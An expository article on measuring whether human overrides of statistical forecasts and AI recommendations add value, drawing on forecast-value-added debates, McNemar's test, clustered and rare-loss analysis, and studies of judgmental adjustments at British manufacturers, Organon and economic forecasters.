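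The journal Foresight published five replies alongside Doherty's article, under titles such as "Using FVA the Right Way" and "FVA Remains Relevant and Valuable". One was by Jeff Baker, a supply-chain consultant who also opposed Vermorel in the debate. Baker cited a survey of eight consumer goods companies in which each 1% reduction in forecast error saved about $1.7 million per billion dollars of revenue, partly through fewer discounts and less obsolete stock. Avoiding forecasts that were too low saved about another $1 million. He also argued that nobody can calculate the return on a forecast by itself, because purchasing, manufacturing and transport decisions all affect the final profit.

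The survey supports the idea that accuracy is usually worth something. It can't establish what a particular adjustment is worth, because the eight companies could show an average saving even if many adjustments saved nothing. Baker's second argument is stronger, and Lokad (2025) concedes part of it, describing measures linked to profit as "messy, business-specific, and verbose".

FVA's supporters have proposed changes themselves. *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added* (de Kok, 2023) suggests a different formula, a different error measure and separate treatment of different kinds of error. Jonathon Karelse, a forecasting consultant, recommends weighting the measure by profit where a company has figures it can trust (*FVA Interview with Jonathon Karelse*, SAS, 2015). This is a sensible compromise for a company with thousands of products, although a product's profit is only a rough guide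 to the cost of getting its forecast wrong.

Comparing the results before and after an override still works if the analyst measures error in pounds instead of units. If both forecasts would have led to the same order, the value added is then correctly zero. The calculation should also include the cost of the reviewers' time. Gilliland also makes this point, asking whether a gain of one percentage point would justify hiring an analyst to review every forecast.

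Doherty also warns that departments will make needless adjustments to look useful if managers judge them by FVA. This can happen, though needless adjustments should score badly over time, and judging departments this way can also lead them to make fewer. Gilliland reports that salespeople at the mattress company Tempur-Pedic made fewer frivolous changes after the company stopped requiring them to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to beat the computer.

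### Yes-or-no decisions

Scoring is simpler when the AI recommends yes or no, because each override either fixes a mistake or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Accepting a recommendation gives the same result as having no reviewer, so accepted cases affect the value added only through the cost of reviewing them.

Suppose an AI recommends whether to pay each of 1,000 invoices, and an audit later establishes the right answer for all of them. The AI was right about 900. Reviewers overrode 80 recommendations, correcting 50 errors and replacing 30 right answers with wrong ones.

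| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

After the overrides, 870 + 50 = 920 decisions were right, so accuracy rose from 90% to 92%. But suppose that each fix saved £200 on average, and each spoiled answer lost £500:

value added = (50 × £200) − (30 × £500) = −£5,000

The reviewers made the decisions more accurate but lost the company money. At these costs, the company needed about 71% of the overrides to be fixes to break even, and only 62.5% were.

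Reviewers' time also costs money. If each of the 1,000 invoices takes three minutes to check, and an hour of a reviewer's time costs £30, the checking costs £1,500 and the value added falls to −£6,500. The calculation includes all 1,000 invoices because reviewers have to check even the ones they accept.

Such costs may differ between fixes and spoiled answers because the two involve different kinds of case. For example, paying a false invoice can cost far more than delaying a genuine one, and reviewers may be better at spotting one of these mistakes than the other. The analyst should therefore estimate the cost of each override from the details of the case where possible, and choose the method before seeing which overrides succeeded.

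### Could it be luck?

Doherty also objects that FVA can't distinguish insight from luck. If sales rise after a manager raises a forecast, they may have risen for a reason the manager never thought of. Doherty concludes that there are only lucky and unlucky adjustments, no matter how long the company collects data.

A single adjustment can turn out well or badly by luck. Over many adjustments, luck should roughly balance out, and an analyst can check whether the reviewers did better than chance. The check won't show whether their reasons were correct. A company can still gain from a reviewer who is reliably right for reasons nobody has written down, but it should also find out whether a simple formula could make the same corrections.

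For yes-or-no overrides, the usual check is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It leaves out the accepted cases and asks how often fixes and spoiled answers would split at least this unevenly if each override were equally likely to be either. With b fixes and c spoiled answers, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

If reviewers had no tendency either way, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 5.0 or more about 2.5% of the time (about 3% by an exact calculation). So the 50/30 split is reasonably good evidence that the overrides improved accuracy.

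If the company had looked at only half as many invoices and found the same proportions, there would be 25 fixes and 15 spoiled answers. The statistic would then be 10² / 40 = 2.5, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time, or 15% by the exact calculation. The smaller sample makes the evidence inconclusive. Reporting that the overrides "made no difference" would be a mistake, because the data are also compatible with a substantial improvement.

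The test has to be paired because the AI and the reviewers judged the same invoices. Differences in difficulty between invoices therefore cancel out, and the two can differ in accuracy only on the 80 overrides. An analyst who treated 90% and 92% as results from two separate sets of 1,000 invoices would calculate about a 12% chance of a gap at least this large arising by luck alone, and would miss the improvement.

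McNemar's test only assesses accuracy, and the financial effect is less certain. With 50 fixes out of 80 overrides, a 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of fixes runs from about 51% to 72%. If each fix gains £200 and each spoiled answer loses £500, the value added is between about −£11,000 and +£500 for every 80 overrides. So the company has fairly good evidence that the overrides improved accuracy, but can't quite rule out that they broke even financially. Once the company deducts £1,500 for the reviewers' time, the whole range is below zero.

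For numerical forecasts, the analyst can calculate the value added by each adjustment, then report the average with a confidence interval. Counting only how many adjustments helped ignores how much each one helped or hurt. A manager who saves 5 units nine times and then loses 100 has helped in 90% of cases but lost 55 units overall.

### Overrides that come in clusters

These calculations treat each override as separate evidence, but overrides often share a cause. Suppose one supplier changed the layout of its invoices in March, the AI misread all of them, and a reviewer noticed the problem and corrected 20. McNemar's test counts 20 successes, although the reviewer had only one insight. Without that supplier, the score would be 30 fixes and 30 spoiled answers.

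Overrides by the same reviewer also tend to resemble each other, since some reviewers are better than others. A standard approximation for the number of independent overrides that a sample is worth is

effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of overrides, k is the number made by each reviewer, and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 if they are no more alike than anybody else's to 1 if they are identical. If eight reviewers made 10 overrides each and ρ is only 0.1, the 80 overrides are worth 80 / 1.9, or about 42. That is nearly as few as in the halved sample, which was inconclusive.

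Davydenko and Fildes report that 2,730 of the 4,779 adjustments (57.1%) improved the forecast, with a 95% confidence interval from 55.7% to 58.5%. Their calculation treats the adjustments as independent, but they involved only 412 products, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The overall figure is far enough above 50% that the interval would still exclude 50% after allowing for a good deal of clustering by product. This is less certain for upward adjustments, of which 53.5% improved the forecast. Clustering by forecaster could matter more than clustering by product, because one person may forecast dozens of products and be too optimistic about all of them.

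One remedy is to resample whole clusters. The analyst draws products at random with replacement, keeping all of each product's adjustments, until the new sample has as many products as the original. Repeating this a few thousand times and recalculating the value added each time gives a range that allows for the similarity among a product's adjustments. The analyst can then do the same with reviewers and use the wider range. With only three or four reviewers, no method gives a reliable range, so it is better to list each person's results and wait for more data.

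Counting products instead of adjustments is a simpler safeguard, since it stops a few heavily adjusted products from dominating the result. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products.

### Rare, large losses

The £500 average loss in the invoice example could be misleading. Suppose 29 of the 30 spoiled answers lost £100 each, and in the other a reviewer approved a fraudulent invoice for £12,100. The total loss is still £15,000, and the value added is still −£5,000. But without that one invoice, the overrides would have gained the company £7,100.

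The fraudulent invoice has to stay in the calculation because the company really did lose £12,100. Extreme percentage errors, by contrast, often come from dividing by a tiny sales figure, so leaving some of them out may do no harm. A single fraudulent invoice is a poor basis for estimating how often such losses happen, so the analyst should report the result with and without the largest loss, then look elsewhere for evidence of its frequency, such as several years of fraud records or the experience of similar companies.

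An absence of large losses can mislead just as badly. If a loss like this happens once in every 80 overrides on average, about 37% of companies with 80 overrides won't have had one. They would see a healthy profit from their overrides and no warning of the risk. Resampling doesn't help, because it can only draw on losses that are already in the data.

If an event hasn't happened in n independent cases, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data is about 3/n. After 80 overrides without a large loss, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as about one in 27. At that rate, losses of £12,100 each would average about £450 per override, more than twice what the company saves each time a reviewer fixes an error.

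## What happened when managers adjusted statistical forecasts

Researchers have probably studied adjustments to sales forecasts more thoroughly than any other kind of override. Companies make thousands of these adjustments and learn within weeks how much they sold.

Much of the evidence comes from a study of four companies in Britain by Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin, Michael Lawrence and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos. Their 2006 working paper contains detailed tables, and Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 summary for working forecasters adds some figures. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) concluded that adjustments had improved accuracy, on average, at three of the four companies. The exception was the retailer, where staff often seem to have been choosing stock levels rather than predicting sales.

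### How often managers stepped in

The other three companies manufactured medicines, food and household cleaning products. They forecast each product's sales monthly, while the retailer did so weekly. Software produced the first figure from past sales alone, using exponential smoothing (an average that gives recent sales more weight) or a similarly simple method. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then met to compare these figures with promotion plans, weather forecasts and news from customers, and agreed on the final forecasts. Forecasters at every company except the pharmaceutical one named promotions as the most important reason for their changes.

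The researchers left out products that sold in very small numbers. The working paper gives these totals:

| Company | Forecasts | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 8% |
| All | 66,068 | 19% |

The overall share is only 19% because 84% of the cases came from the retailer. Its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they can't have spent long on most of them. Fildes and Goodwin write that the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, which is hard to reproduce from the table. The three manufacturers' rates average 72%, and including the retailer lowers the average to about 56%, so the 75% seems to describe the manufacturers alone.

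Neither figure is a good measure of how often managers disagreed with the software, because a busy forecaster may leave a forecast alone without having an opinion about it. The adjustment rate may also vary within a single meeting. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, then get tired and accept the rest unchanged.

### Raising a forecast and lowering it

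At the manufacturers, lowering a forecast helped much more than raising one. The table compares the software's forecasts with the final ones and with naive forecasts. The averages are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPEs) and exclude the most extreme 2% of cases.

| | Raised (4,013) | Lowered (3,392) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, naive forecast | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| Average error, software | 29.1% | 46.9% |
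| Average error, after adjustment | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error, software | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error, after adjustment | 17.6% | 15.7% |

The statistical forecasts that staff raised had been a good deal more accurate than the naive forecast, but after the adjustment they were no more accurate on average. The forecasts that staff lowered had been less accurate than the naive forecast, but after the adjustment they were much more accurate than it.

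Together, the two groups account for an improvement that Fildes and Goodwin report for the manufacturers:

(3,392 × 20.3 − 4,013 × 10.5) / 7,405 = 3.6 percentage points

Fildes and Goodwin also write that a ban on raising forecasts would have increased this gain to over 20 points. That figure seems to cover only the forecasts that staff lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that staff adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points, still far more than 3.6.

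But the median error fell in both groups, so the typical raised forecast became slightly more accurate. The average got worse because some raised forecasts became much less accurate. The working paper's breakdown shows where this happened. Changes in error are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the adjustment helped.

| What staff did | Share of raises or cuts | Average change in error | Median change in error |
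|---|---|---|---|
| Raised, but not far enough | 33.6% | −16 | −15 |
| Raised too far | 32.0% | +8 | −1 |
| Raised, but should have lowered | 34.4% | +44 | +22 |
| Lowered, but not far enough | 46.5% | −47 | −21 |
| Lowered too far | 25.2% | −15 | −3 |
| Lowered, but should have raised | 28.3% | +11 | +11 |

Staff moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 34% of raises and 28% of cuts. The rates are similar, but the average wrong raise added four times as much error as the average wrong cut. Wrong raises added about 15 points to the average error of all raised forecasts (34.4% of raises, at an average of 44 points each), which is more than the whole increase in that error. The average error added by a wrong raise was twice the median, because a few of them added very large errors.

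Some of this imbalance comes from arithmetic rather than judgment. A forecaster can raise a forecast without limit but can't cut it below zero. Percentage errors exaggerate the difference because they are biased against raises.

Davydenko and Fildes, whose measure avoids that bias, found that raises at the household products company reduced error slightly and cuts reduced it much more. Cuts also helped more often, improving the forecast 66.1% of the time, compared with 53.5% for raises. So the difference between raising and lowering survives a better measure, but at this company the conclusion that raises did harm on average does not. (The recalculation covers only one of the three manufacturers.)

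The manufacturers' staff were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to raise, but they typically seem to have raised them about twice as far as they should have. Before the change, the median error was 9.8% of sales too low, so many of the products did need a higher forecast. Afterwards, it was 9.4% too high. Staff judged cuts better, moving the median error from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low.

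At the retailer, about half of the increases managers made to the software's forecasts were in the wrong direction, compared with 21% of the cuts. The median error of the forecasts they increased had been zero, so those forecasts were not generally too low.

### Why larger adjustments did better

In their 2009 article, Fildes and colleagues reported that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more on average, while smaller ones often reduced it. The working paper compares the larger half of the adjustments in each direction with the smaller half. At the manufacturers, staff got the direction right in 74% of the larger upward adjustments and 55% of the smaller ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%.

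Staff were better at choosing the direction of an adjustment when they made large changes, and the fact that large adjustments can remove more error doesn't explain this. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that forecasters make a large adjustment only when they have a very good reason, because senior managers may notice if it goes badly wrong. When the information is doubtful, they hedge by making a small change.

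For example, a planner might raise one product's forecast by 60% after a supermarket confirms a promotion, and another's by 5% on a vague feeling that sales are picking up. The first adjustment is more likely to be in the right direction because the planner has better information. Raising the second forecast by 60% would not improve that information, and would make the error larger if the feeling was wrong. If a company told its forecasters to be bolder, its large adjustments could therefore become less reliable.

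There is also evidence that staff were already making adjustments that were too large. In the working paper, forecasts became more biased as adjustments got larger, which suggests that people gave too much weight to the news they considered most important, and so could adjust in the right direction but go too far.

After adjustment, 3.1% of the forecasts had errors of more than 250% of actual sales. Forecasts can't be negative, so a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%. These forecasts must therefore all have been more than three and a half times actual sales. In some cases, the software's forecast may have been too high and staff reduced it too little, but the group also includes forecasts that staff raised far too much.

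Large adjustments can therefore be better than small ones in most cases and still include the worst mistakes. Fildes and Goodwin's chart of results by size uses the median error, which a few very large errors barely affect. The chart is good evidence that most large adjustments had a sound basis, but it doesn't show how much a company would lose from the ones that didn't.

Steady sales also mattered, though less than size. Adjustments helped more when a product's sales varied less, perhaps because the effect of a real event is then easier to distinguish from chance.

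### The pooled study

Four companies are a small sample, and staff at one of them weren't always trying to forecast. The 2025 analysis of about 147,000 forecasts by Fildes and colleagues is therefore a useful check. In that analysis, adjustments typically improved the forecasts for just over half of products.

Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments typically improved them, particularly when the adjustments were large. This supports the earlier finding about size for downward adjustments, but it is no reason to trust large upward ones.

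Results varied widely across the datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the analysis, report that improvements in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4%. These figures seem to be the share of products in each dataset whose forecasts improved. If so, adjustments helped about one product in six in the worst dataset and five in six in the best. A manager therefore can't assume that the average applies to the company's own forecasters.

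In the pooled study, Fildes and colleagues also found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the software lacked, which weakens the usual argument for letting people adjust forecasts. Instead, forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales. In a talk about the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) gave a large error in the previous forecast as an example of what prompts an adjustment. Such an error might mean the software has missed a lasting change, but it might also be chance, in which case correcting for it will usually make the next forecast worse.

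The forecasters could still have had plenty of private information and used it badly, for instance by correctly expecting a promotion to raise sales but overestimating the effect.

### A company where experts usually lost to the model

The evidence least favourable to managers' adjustments comes from the Dutch pharmaceutical company Organon. Its head office sent statistical forecasts to managers in 35 countries, who could replace them with their own and whose bonuses depended partly on how well they did. Franses and Legerstee compared the two sets of forecasts over 25 months from October 2004 in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* (2007). The managers raised forecasts more often than they lowered them, and on average their forecasts were worse than the model's.

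Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, concluded that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, which they attributed to experts giving their own contribution too much weight. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product line.) Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that the managers' forecasts were less accurate than the model's at every horizon, although the loss was smallest for the most distant months.

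One reason these managers looked worse than those at the British manufacturers may be that they had a better model to beat. Organon's software tried a range of methods every month, re-estimated them with the latest sales and chose one according to its recent performance. The software at the four British companies was much cruder.

The error measure may be the other reason. The 2010 analysis used squared percentage errors. Davydenko and Fildes point out that these are even more sensitive to extreme cases than ordinary percentage errors and share their bias against raised forecasts. In the 2007 results, the median difference between experts and model still favoured the model, but it was much closer to zero than the average. So a typical manager may have done only slightly worse than the model, while a few did much worse.

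Organon's results also seem to contradict the finding about the size of adjustments. The 2007 analysis found that smaller adjustments generally led to better forecasts, although some very large ones helped. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts relative to model*, again found that experts whose forecasts were closer to the model's made smaller errors.

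The two findings can both be true because the studies compared different things. Fildes and colleagues compared large and small adjustments within the same company, where a large one could be a sign of unusually good information. Franses and Legerstee averaged over all forecasts for a product category in a country, so they mostly compared managers who habitually stayed close to the model with those who habitually departed from it. A manager who makes a large change every month probably doesn't have a special reason each time.

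Many of the large departures may have been disagreements between two separate forecasts rather than adjustments to the model's. Franses and Legerstee describe a survey of 42 of these experts in which 22 said they did not use the model's forecast as an input to their own. They also more often gave forecasts higher than the model's.

Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, found that a weighted combination of the statistical and managers' forecasts was usually more accurate than either alone. That fits their view that the managers had something useful to add but relied too heavily on their own opinions.

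Other companies have had better results. Fahimnia and colleagues describe a study by Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan, also using pharmaceutical data, in which adjustments improved accuracy and had a significant effect on stock and service levels. That effect matters because more accurate forecasts don't always change stock or service levels. The 2006 working paper reviews four older studies of a single company, in which Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that managers' revisions tended to improve accuracy, sometimes only marginally, but also to introduce bias.

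### Economists and their models

Economic forecasters also adjust their models' results, but they make far fewer forecasts than a retailer does and can give each one much more thought. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (Pedersen, 2024) reviews early research by McNees and by Clements, who used unpublished material to measure the role of judgment in American and British forecasts. Both found that judgment tended to improve accuracy, although McNees also found that forecasters tended to adjust too far.

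Pedersen's own results look much worse. Between 2000 and 2022, judgment improved accuracy for fewer than a third of the economists who gave Bloomberg forecasts of the official estimate of US economic growth for a quarter that had just ended.

Pedersen couldn't see the economists' models and instead used the median of all their predictions as the baseline, counting any difference from it as judgment. But the median already includes everyone's judgment, and it is hard to beat because some individual errors cancel out when many forecasts are combined. The result is good evidence that few economists consistently beat the consensus, but not much evidence about whether they improved on their own models. The studies with access to the unpublished material deserve more weight on that question.

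Pedersen also found that economists whose forecasts were above the median for the first official estimate tended to be above it for the two revisions as well. They may have anchored on their earlier forecast, although someone with a good reason to expect strong growth might also have stuck to it.

A study of International Monetary Fund forecasts tried to reconstruct the missing baseline with statistical models. *Benchmarking Judgmentally Adjusted Forecasts (Digest Summary)* (Bernardi, 2017) reports that experts' adjustments helped in about one in four quarters, mainly during economic recoveries. Two of the examples are from late 2009, when the world was coming out of the financial crisis. Experts could plausibly have noticed recoveries before the models could detect them, but the study covered only the United States and the Netherlands. It also included few recoveries, and a forecaster who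 was always optimistic would have looked good in those too.

### Were the promotions just late?

One innocent explanation for the poor record of upward adjustments is that managers were right about promotions but wrong about their timing. Suppose a planner raises the March forecast because of a promotion, but customers don't respond until April. The March adjustment will be wrong-sided even though the planner was right that the promotion would work.

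Fildes and colleagues checked this by looking at adjustments made in the period after a wrong-sided one. If the expected sales had arrived late, few of them should have been wrong-sided. At the manufacturers, 33.0% were wrong-sided, slightly more than the 31.6% for all adjustments.

This isn't decisive by itself, since a planner who thought the promotion had failed might have cut the April forecast and been wrong again because of the same delay. But a planner who raised the April forecast should have done well if the missing sales were about to arrive. Instead, 43.3% of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong-sided adjustment were also wrong-sided, compared with 34.4% of all upward adjustments. The test could miss delays of several months, and some promotions surely were late, but lateness doesn't seem to be the main problem.

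### Optimism, pressure and the cost of running out

Fildes and Goodwin think optimism is the most likely explanation. If people were optimistic about sales in general, though, they should also have been reluctant to cut forecasts. The working paper argues that they were, because cuts were more often too small than too large. But that comparison leaves out the 28% of cuts that should have been raises. With those included, the lowered forecasts were below actual sales slightly more often than above them.

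The manufacturers' results therefore look more like optimism about particular events than general optimism. Promotions are a plausible source, since the company has chosen them, is spending money on them and employs people to make them work, who may also be in the meeting that sets the forecast. The records don't show whether a planner believed marketing's estimate or doubted it but entered it to avoid an argument. In an earlier study that Fildes and colleagues cite, 92% of forecasters at a large multinational thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

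Politics can push forecasts down as well as up. The working paper also cites an American survey in which 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low. A company that assumes its staff are optimists could therefore correct their forecasts in the wrong direction.

Forecasters may also aim high on purpose because running out of stock costs more than having some left over. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters considered forecasting too low the more costly mistake. This probably accounts for much of the retailer's bias. It explains the manufacturers' bias less convincingly, because a general preference for spare stock should have pushed up all of their forecasts. Forecasts that staff left alone had a median error of only 1.4% on the high side, and those they lowered ended slightly too low. The pharmaceutical company did prefer to forecast too high, yet it showed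 the least bias of the four.

The cost of running out of stock might still matter more before a promotion. In the experiment by Fahimnia and colleagues, a high service-level target inflated forecasts more during promotions. Optimism about sales and caution about running out would then both raise the forecast, and sales records alone could not show how much each contributed.

The illusion of control, the feeling that effort gives a forecaster some power over chance movements, better explains why people adjust so many forecasts than why they raise them too far. In a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor, described in the working paper, participants kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed them that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

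Habit may have a similar effect. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) found that they could largely predict an Organon manager's adjustments from past data. The manager's own earlier adjustments had about three times as much weight in the prediction as the model's past errors. If managers had mostly been reacting to unusual events, their adjustments should have been much harder to predict.

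### How much depended on weak software

The cuts improved accuracy so much partly because the software's forecasts were poor. The forecasts that the manufacturers' staff lowered were, on average, less accurate than repeating last month's sales, which left a lot of error to remove. None of the four companies had tuned its forecasting method to get the best results from the software. Some forecasters believed that old data were irrelevant, and Fildes and Goodwin found methods that used only the last six months of sales, too short a period to reveal a seasonal pattern.

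Adjustments in the same direction as the latest change in sales reduced the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 points after a fall. Adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the events behind the same-direction adjustments had already begun to affect sales. If so, software that reacted faster to recent sales might have made some of the same corrections.

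Poor software can't directly explain the upward adjustments, because managers made them to forecasts that were already fairly good. It may have encouraged them indirectly, since people who often see a system make obvious mistakes have less reason to leave its forecasts alone when they are right.

Better software doesn't necessarily make people better at adjusting its forecasts. Fahimnia and colleagues describe several studies of statistical models that account for promotions. In one, by De Baets and Harvey, giving forecasters the best possible statistical forecasts, which fully included the effects of promotions, almost eliminated their biases and reduced random error by 20%. But Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes found that people working with promotional models often misinterpreted the information, adjusted too much and made the forecasts less accurate.

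An adjustment could make a forecast less accurate by counting the same promotion twice. If the software ignores promotions, a planner who knows about one has a good reason to raise the forecast. But if the software has already added 200 units for the promotion, adding another 200 is a mistake, even though the planner is right about the promotion. The same could happen with a machine-learning system that uses promotion plans, prices and weather, especially if the reviewer can't see which of them it has taken into account.

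## Testing whether overrides carry information or noise

An override can contain information and still do harm, for example when a planner adjusts a forecast for a promotion that the software has already counted. An organisation that forecasts numbers can measure the information and the harm separately, using only the recommendation, the adjustment and the outcome.

### The slope test

For each adjusted forecast, let e be the outcome minus the recommendation and let a be the adjustment, both signed. When the manager in the first example raised a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales were 580, e was −20 and a was +50. A perfect adjustment would have been equal to e.

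The test fits a straight line through the origin, e = b × a, to all the adjustments. Its slope is

b = mean of (e × a) / mean of a²

If b is 0.8, then when reviewers add 100 units, the recommendation is typically about 80 units too low.

To see what this means for accuracy, suppose the organisation applies only a fraction k of each adjustment. The remaining error is e − ka, so the mean squared error is

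mean of (e − ka)² = mean of e² − 2k × mean of (e × a) + k² × mean of a²

The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the untouched recommendations. The definition of b makes the mean of (e × a) equal to b times the mean of a², so the improvement is

gain = (2kb − k²) × mean of a²

For full overrides, k is 1 and the gain is (2b − 1) times the mean of a², so they help only if b is more than 1/2. The gain is largest when k equals b, where it is b² times the mean of a².

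The table assumes a mean squared adjustment of 2,500, the value a company would get if every adjustment were 50 units up or down.

| Slope b | Gain from full overrides | Best fraction to apply | Gain at that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +3,500 | 120% | +3,600 |
| 0.8 | +1,500 | 80% | +1,600 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | +625 |
| 0.3 | −1,000 | 30% | +225 |
| 0 | −2,500 | 0% | 0 |

A slope above 1 means reviewers adjust too little. A slope of 0 means their adjustments are noise, and a negative slope means they tend to adjust in the wrong direction. At 0.3, reviewers know something useful, but they move the forecast so far that it becomes less accurate overall. A company that looked only at accuracy would probably conclude that the reviewers knew nothing.

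Since 2b − 1 equals b² − (1 − b)², the gain from full overrides is the value of the information in the adjustments minus a penalty for getting their size wrong. At a slope of 0.3, the value of the information is 225 and the penalty is 1,225.

The analyst should compare the slope with both 0 and 1/2, using a confidence interval that allows for clusters of related overrides. An interval from 0.1 to 0.7 would be good evidence that reviewers know something but would leave open whether their overrides help.

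Squaring gives large adjustments a lot of influence, so a company with products of very different sizes should first divide e and a by each product's typical error. The line also has no intercept, so a reviewer can get a good slope just by correcting a constant bias. If the software is always 50 units too low and a reviewer always adds 50, the slope is a perfect 1, but the company could get the same benefit by correcting the software. Fitting the line again with an intercept shows whether the reviewer can tell which forecasts need more correction than others.

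### Separate slopes for separate kinds of override

Suppose half of a company's adjustments respond to confirmed events and have a slope of 0.9, while the other half are hunches of the same typical size with a slope of 0.1. The overall slope is 0.5, so the overrides seem not to improve accuracy. If the mean squared adjustment is 2,500, applying half of every adjustment would reduce the mean squared error by 625. Applying 90% of each event-based adjustment and 10% of each hunch would reduce it by 1,025.

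In the four-company study, the value of an adjustment also depended on its direction. Fildes and colleagues predicted sales from the software's forecast and the adjustment, estimating a weight for each from the data. At the manufacturers, the weight on the adjustment was 0.45 for raised forecasts and 0.99 for lowered ones. (The weight on the software's forecast was almost exactly 1, so these figures should be close to b.) Applied in full, the raises therefore slightly increased squared error compared with the software's forecast alone, while the cuts needed no correction. The retailer's weights were 0.27 and 0.62, but its staff were often choosing stock levels, so these weights are a poor guide to how well the staff could predict sales.

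When the best fraction is calculated from past outcomes, even random adjustments will usually seem to contain a little information, because b² can't be negative. An analyst should therefore estimate the slope on one period and test it on a later one. Fildes and colleagues estimated the weights on about 80% of each company's data and applied them to the rest. The table gives the average percentage error in the later period.

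| | Software | After adjustment | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

Reweighting improved on the staff's forecasts in every row, so the staff's mistakes about size were consistent enough to correct. For the manufacturers' raises, reweighting only brought the average error back to roughly the software's level. But the median error was 18.9%, compared with 21.0% for the software, which suggests that the raises contained some information.

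Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, used the error that remained after the adjustment, which has a slope of b − 1 when regressed on a. For a consumer goods company with 413 products, a straight line would have implied applying about half of each adjustment, although a curve fitted better. On held-back data, the staff's forecasts were about 7% more accurate than the software's, and the corrected forecasts were about 16% more accurate. The 7% gain is compatible with a slope near 1/2 because the accuracy measure uses absolute errors, which give less weight than squared errors to a few very bad adjustments.

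### Did reviewers use what they already knew?

If the reviewer's adjustment predicts the error in the final forecast, the adjustment was the wrong size. Other facts available at the time, such as last month's sales or last month's error, should not predict the error either. Forecasters call a forecast *efficient* if no such fact does. To test this, an analyst regresses the error (the outcome minus the final forecast) on the known facts. A slope reliably different from zero means the reviewer could have made better use of that fact.

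Fildes and colleagues ran this test with the software's forecast and the sales and errors from the previous two periods. None of the four companies passed. At the manufacturers, these facts accounted for between 8% and 25% of the variation in the remaining errors, depending on the company and the direction of the adjustment. At the retailer, they accounted for between 41% and 77%. When its staff raised a forecast, an error of 100 units in the previous week went with an error of about 57 units in the same direction this week, other things being equal. Staff could have removed much of that error just by looking at how the last forecast had turned out, if they had the figures in time. (At all four companies, the latest sales figure was only provisional when staff made the next forecast.)

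The researchers also concluded that staff relied too heavily on the software, because their final forecasts tended to be too high when the software's forecast was high. This conclusion is less convincing because the regressions had no intercept, so a general habit of forecasting too high could have produced the same pattern. That habit could also have made the retailer's errors look more predictable from specific facts than they were.

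Running the test on the software's errors as well helps show whether a fault comes from the software or the reviewer. If last month's error predicts both the software's next error and the reviewer's, the reviewer has failed to fix a fault in the software. If it predicts only the reviewer's, the reviewer has introduced the fault.

### People with nothing to add

If the system already makes good use of the data and the reviewer has no other information, b should be close to zero and each adjustment should do harm in proportion to the square of its size. It would then be sensible to leave the forecast alone, but people in laboratory experiments often adjust it anyway.

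The reward scheme may help explain why participants in Lim and O'Connor's 1995 experiment kept adjusting to their own detriment. Feddersen (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* that the scheme was winner-takes-all, which encourages extreme forecasts because a bold departure offers the best chance of beating everyone else.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful forecast. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodwin and Fildes (1999) in which participants disregarded the statistical forecast when allowing for the effects of promotions. The same experiment is part of the evidence that adjusting for an event missing from the model usually helps, provided the information is reliable and random variation doesn't hide the event's effect.

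Weak information is harder to use well. Feddersen describes an experiment in which participants persistently acted on rumours that gave only the direction of the change needed, even though the rumours were right just 62.5% of the time. Suppose that every forecast is wrong by 100 units and a rumour of this quality is the only clue to the direction. The adjustment that minimises the mean squared error is only 25 units. An adjustment of 50 units leaves the error unchanged, and a larger one increases it. Adjusting by the full 100 units would raise the mean squared error from 10,000 to 15,000, despite being in the right direction most of the time.

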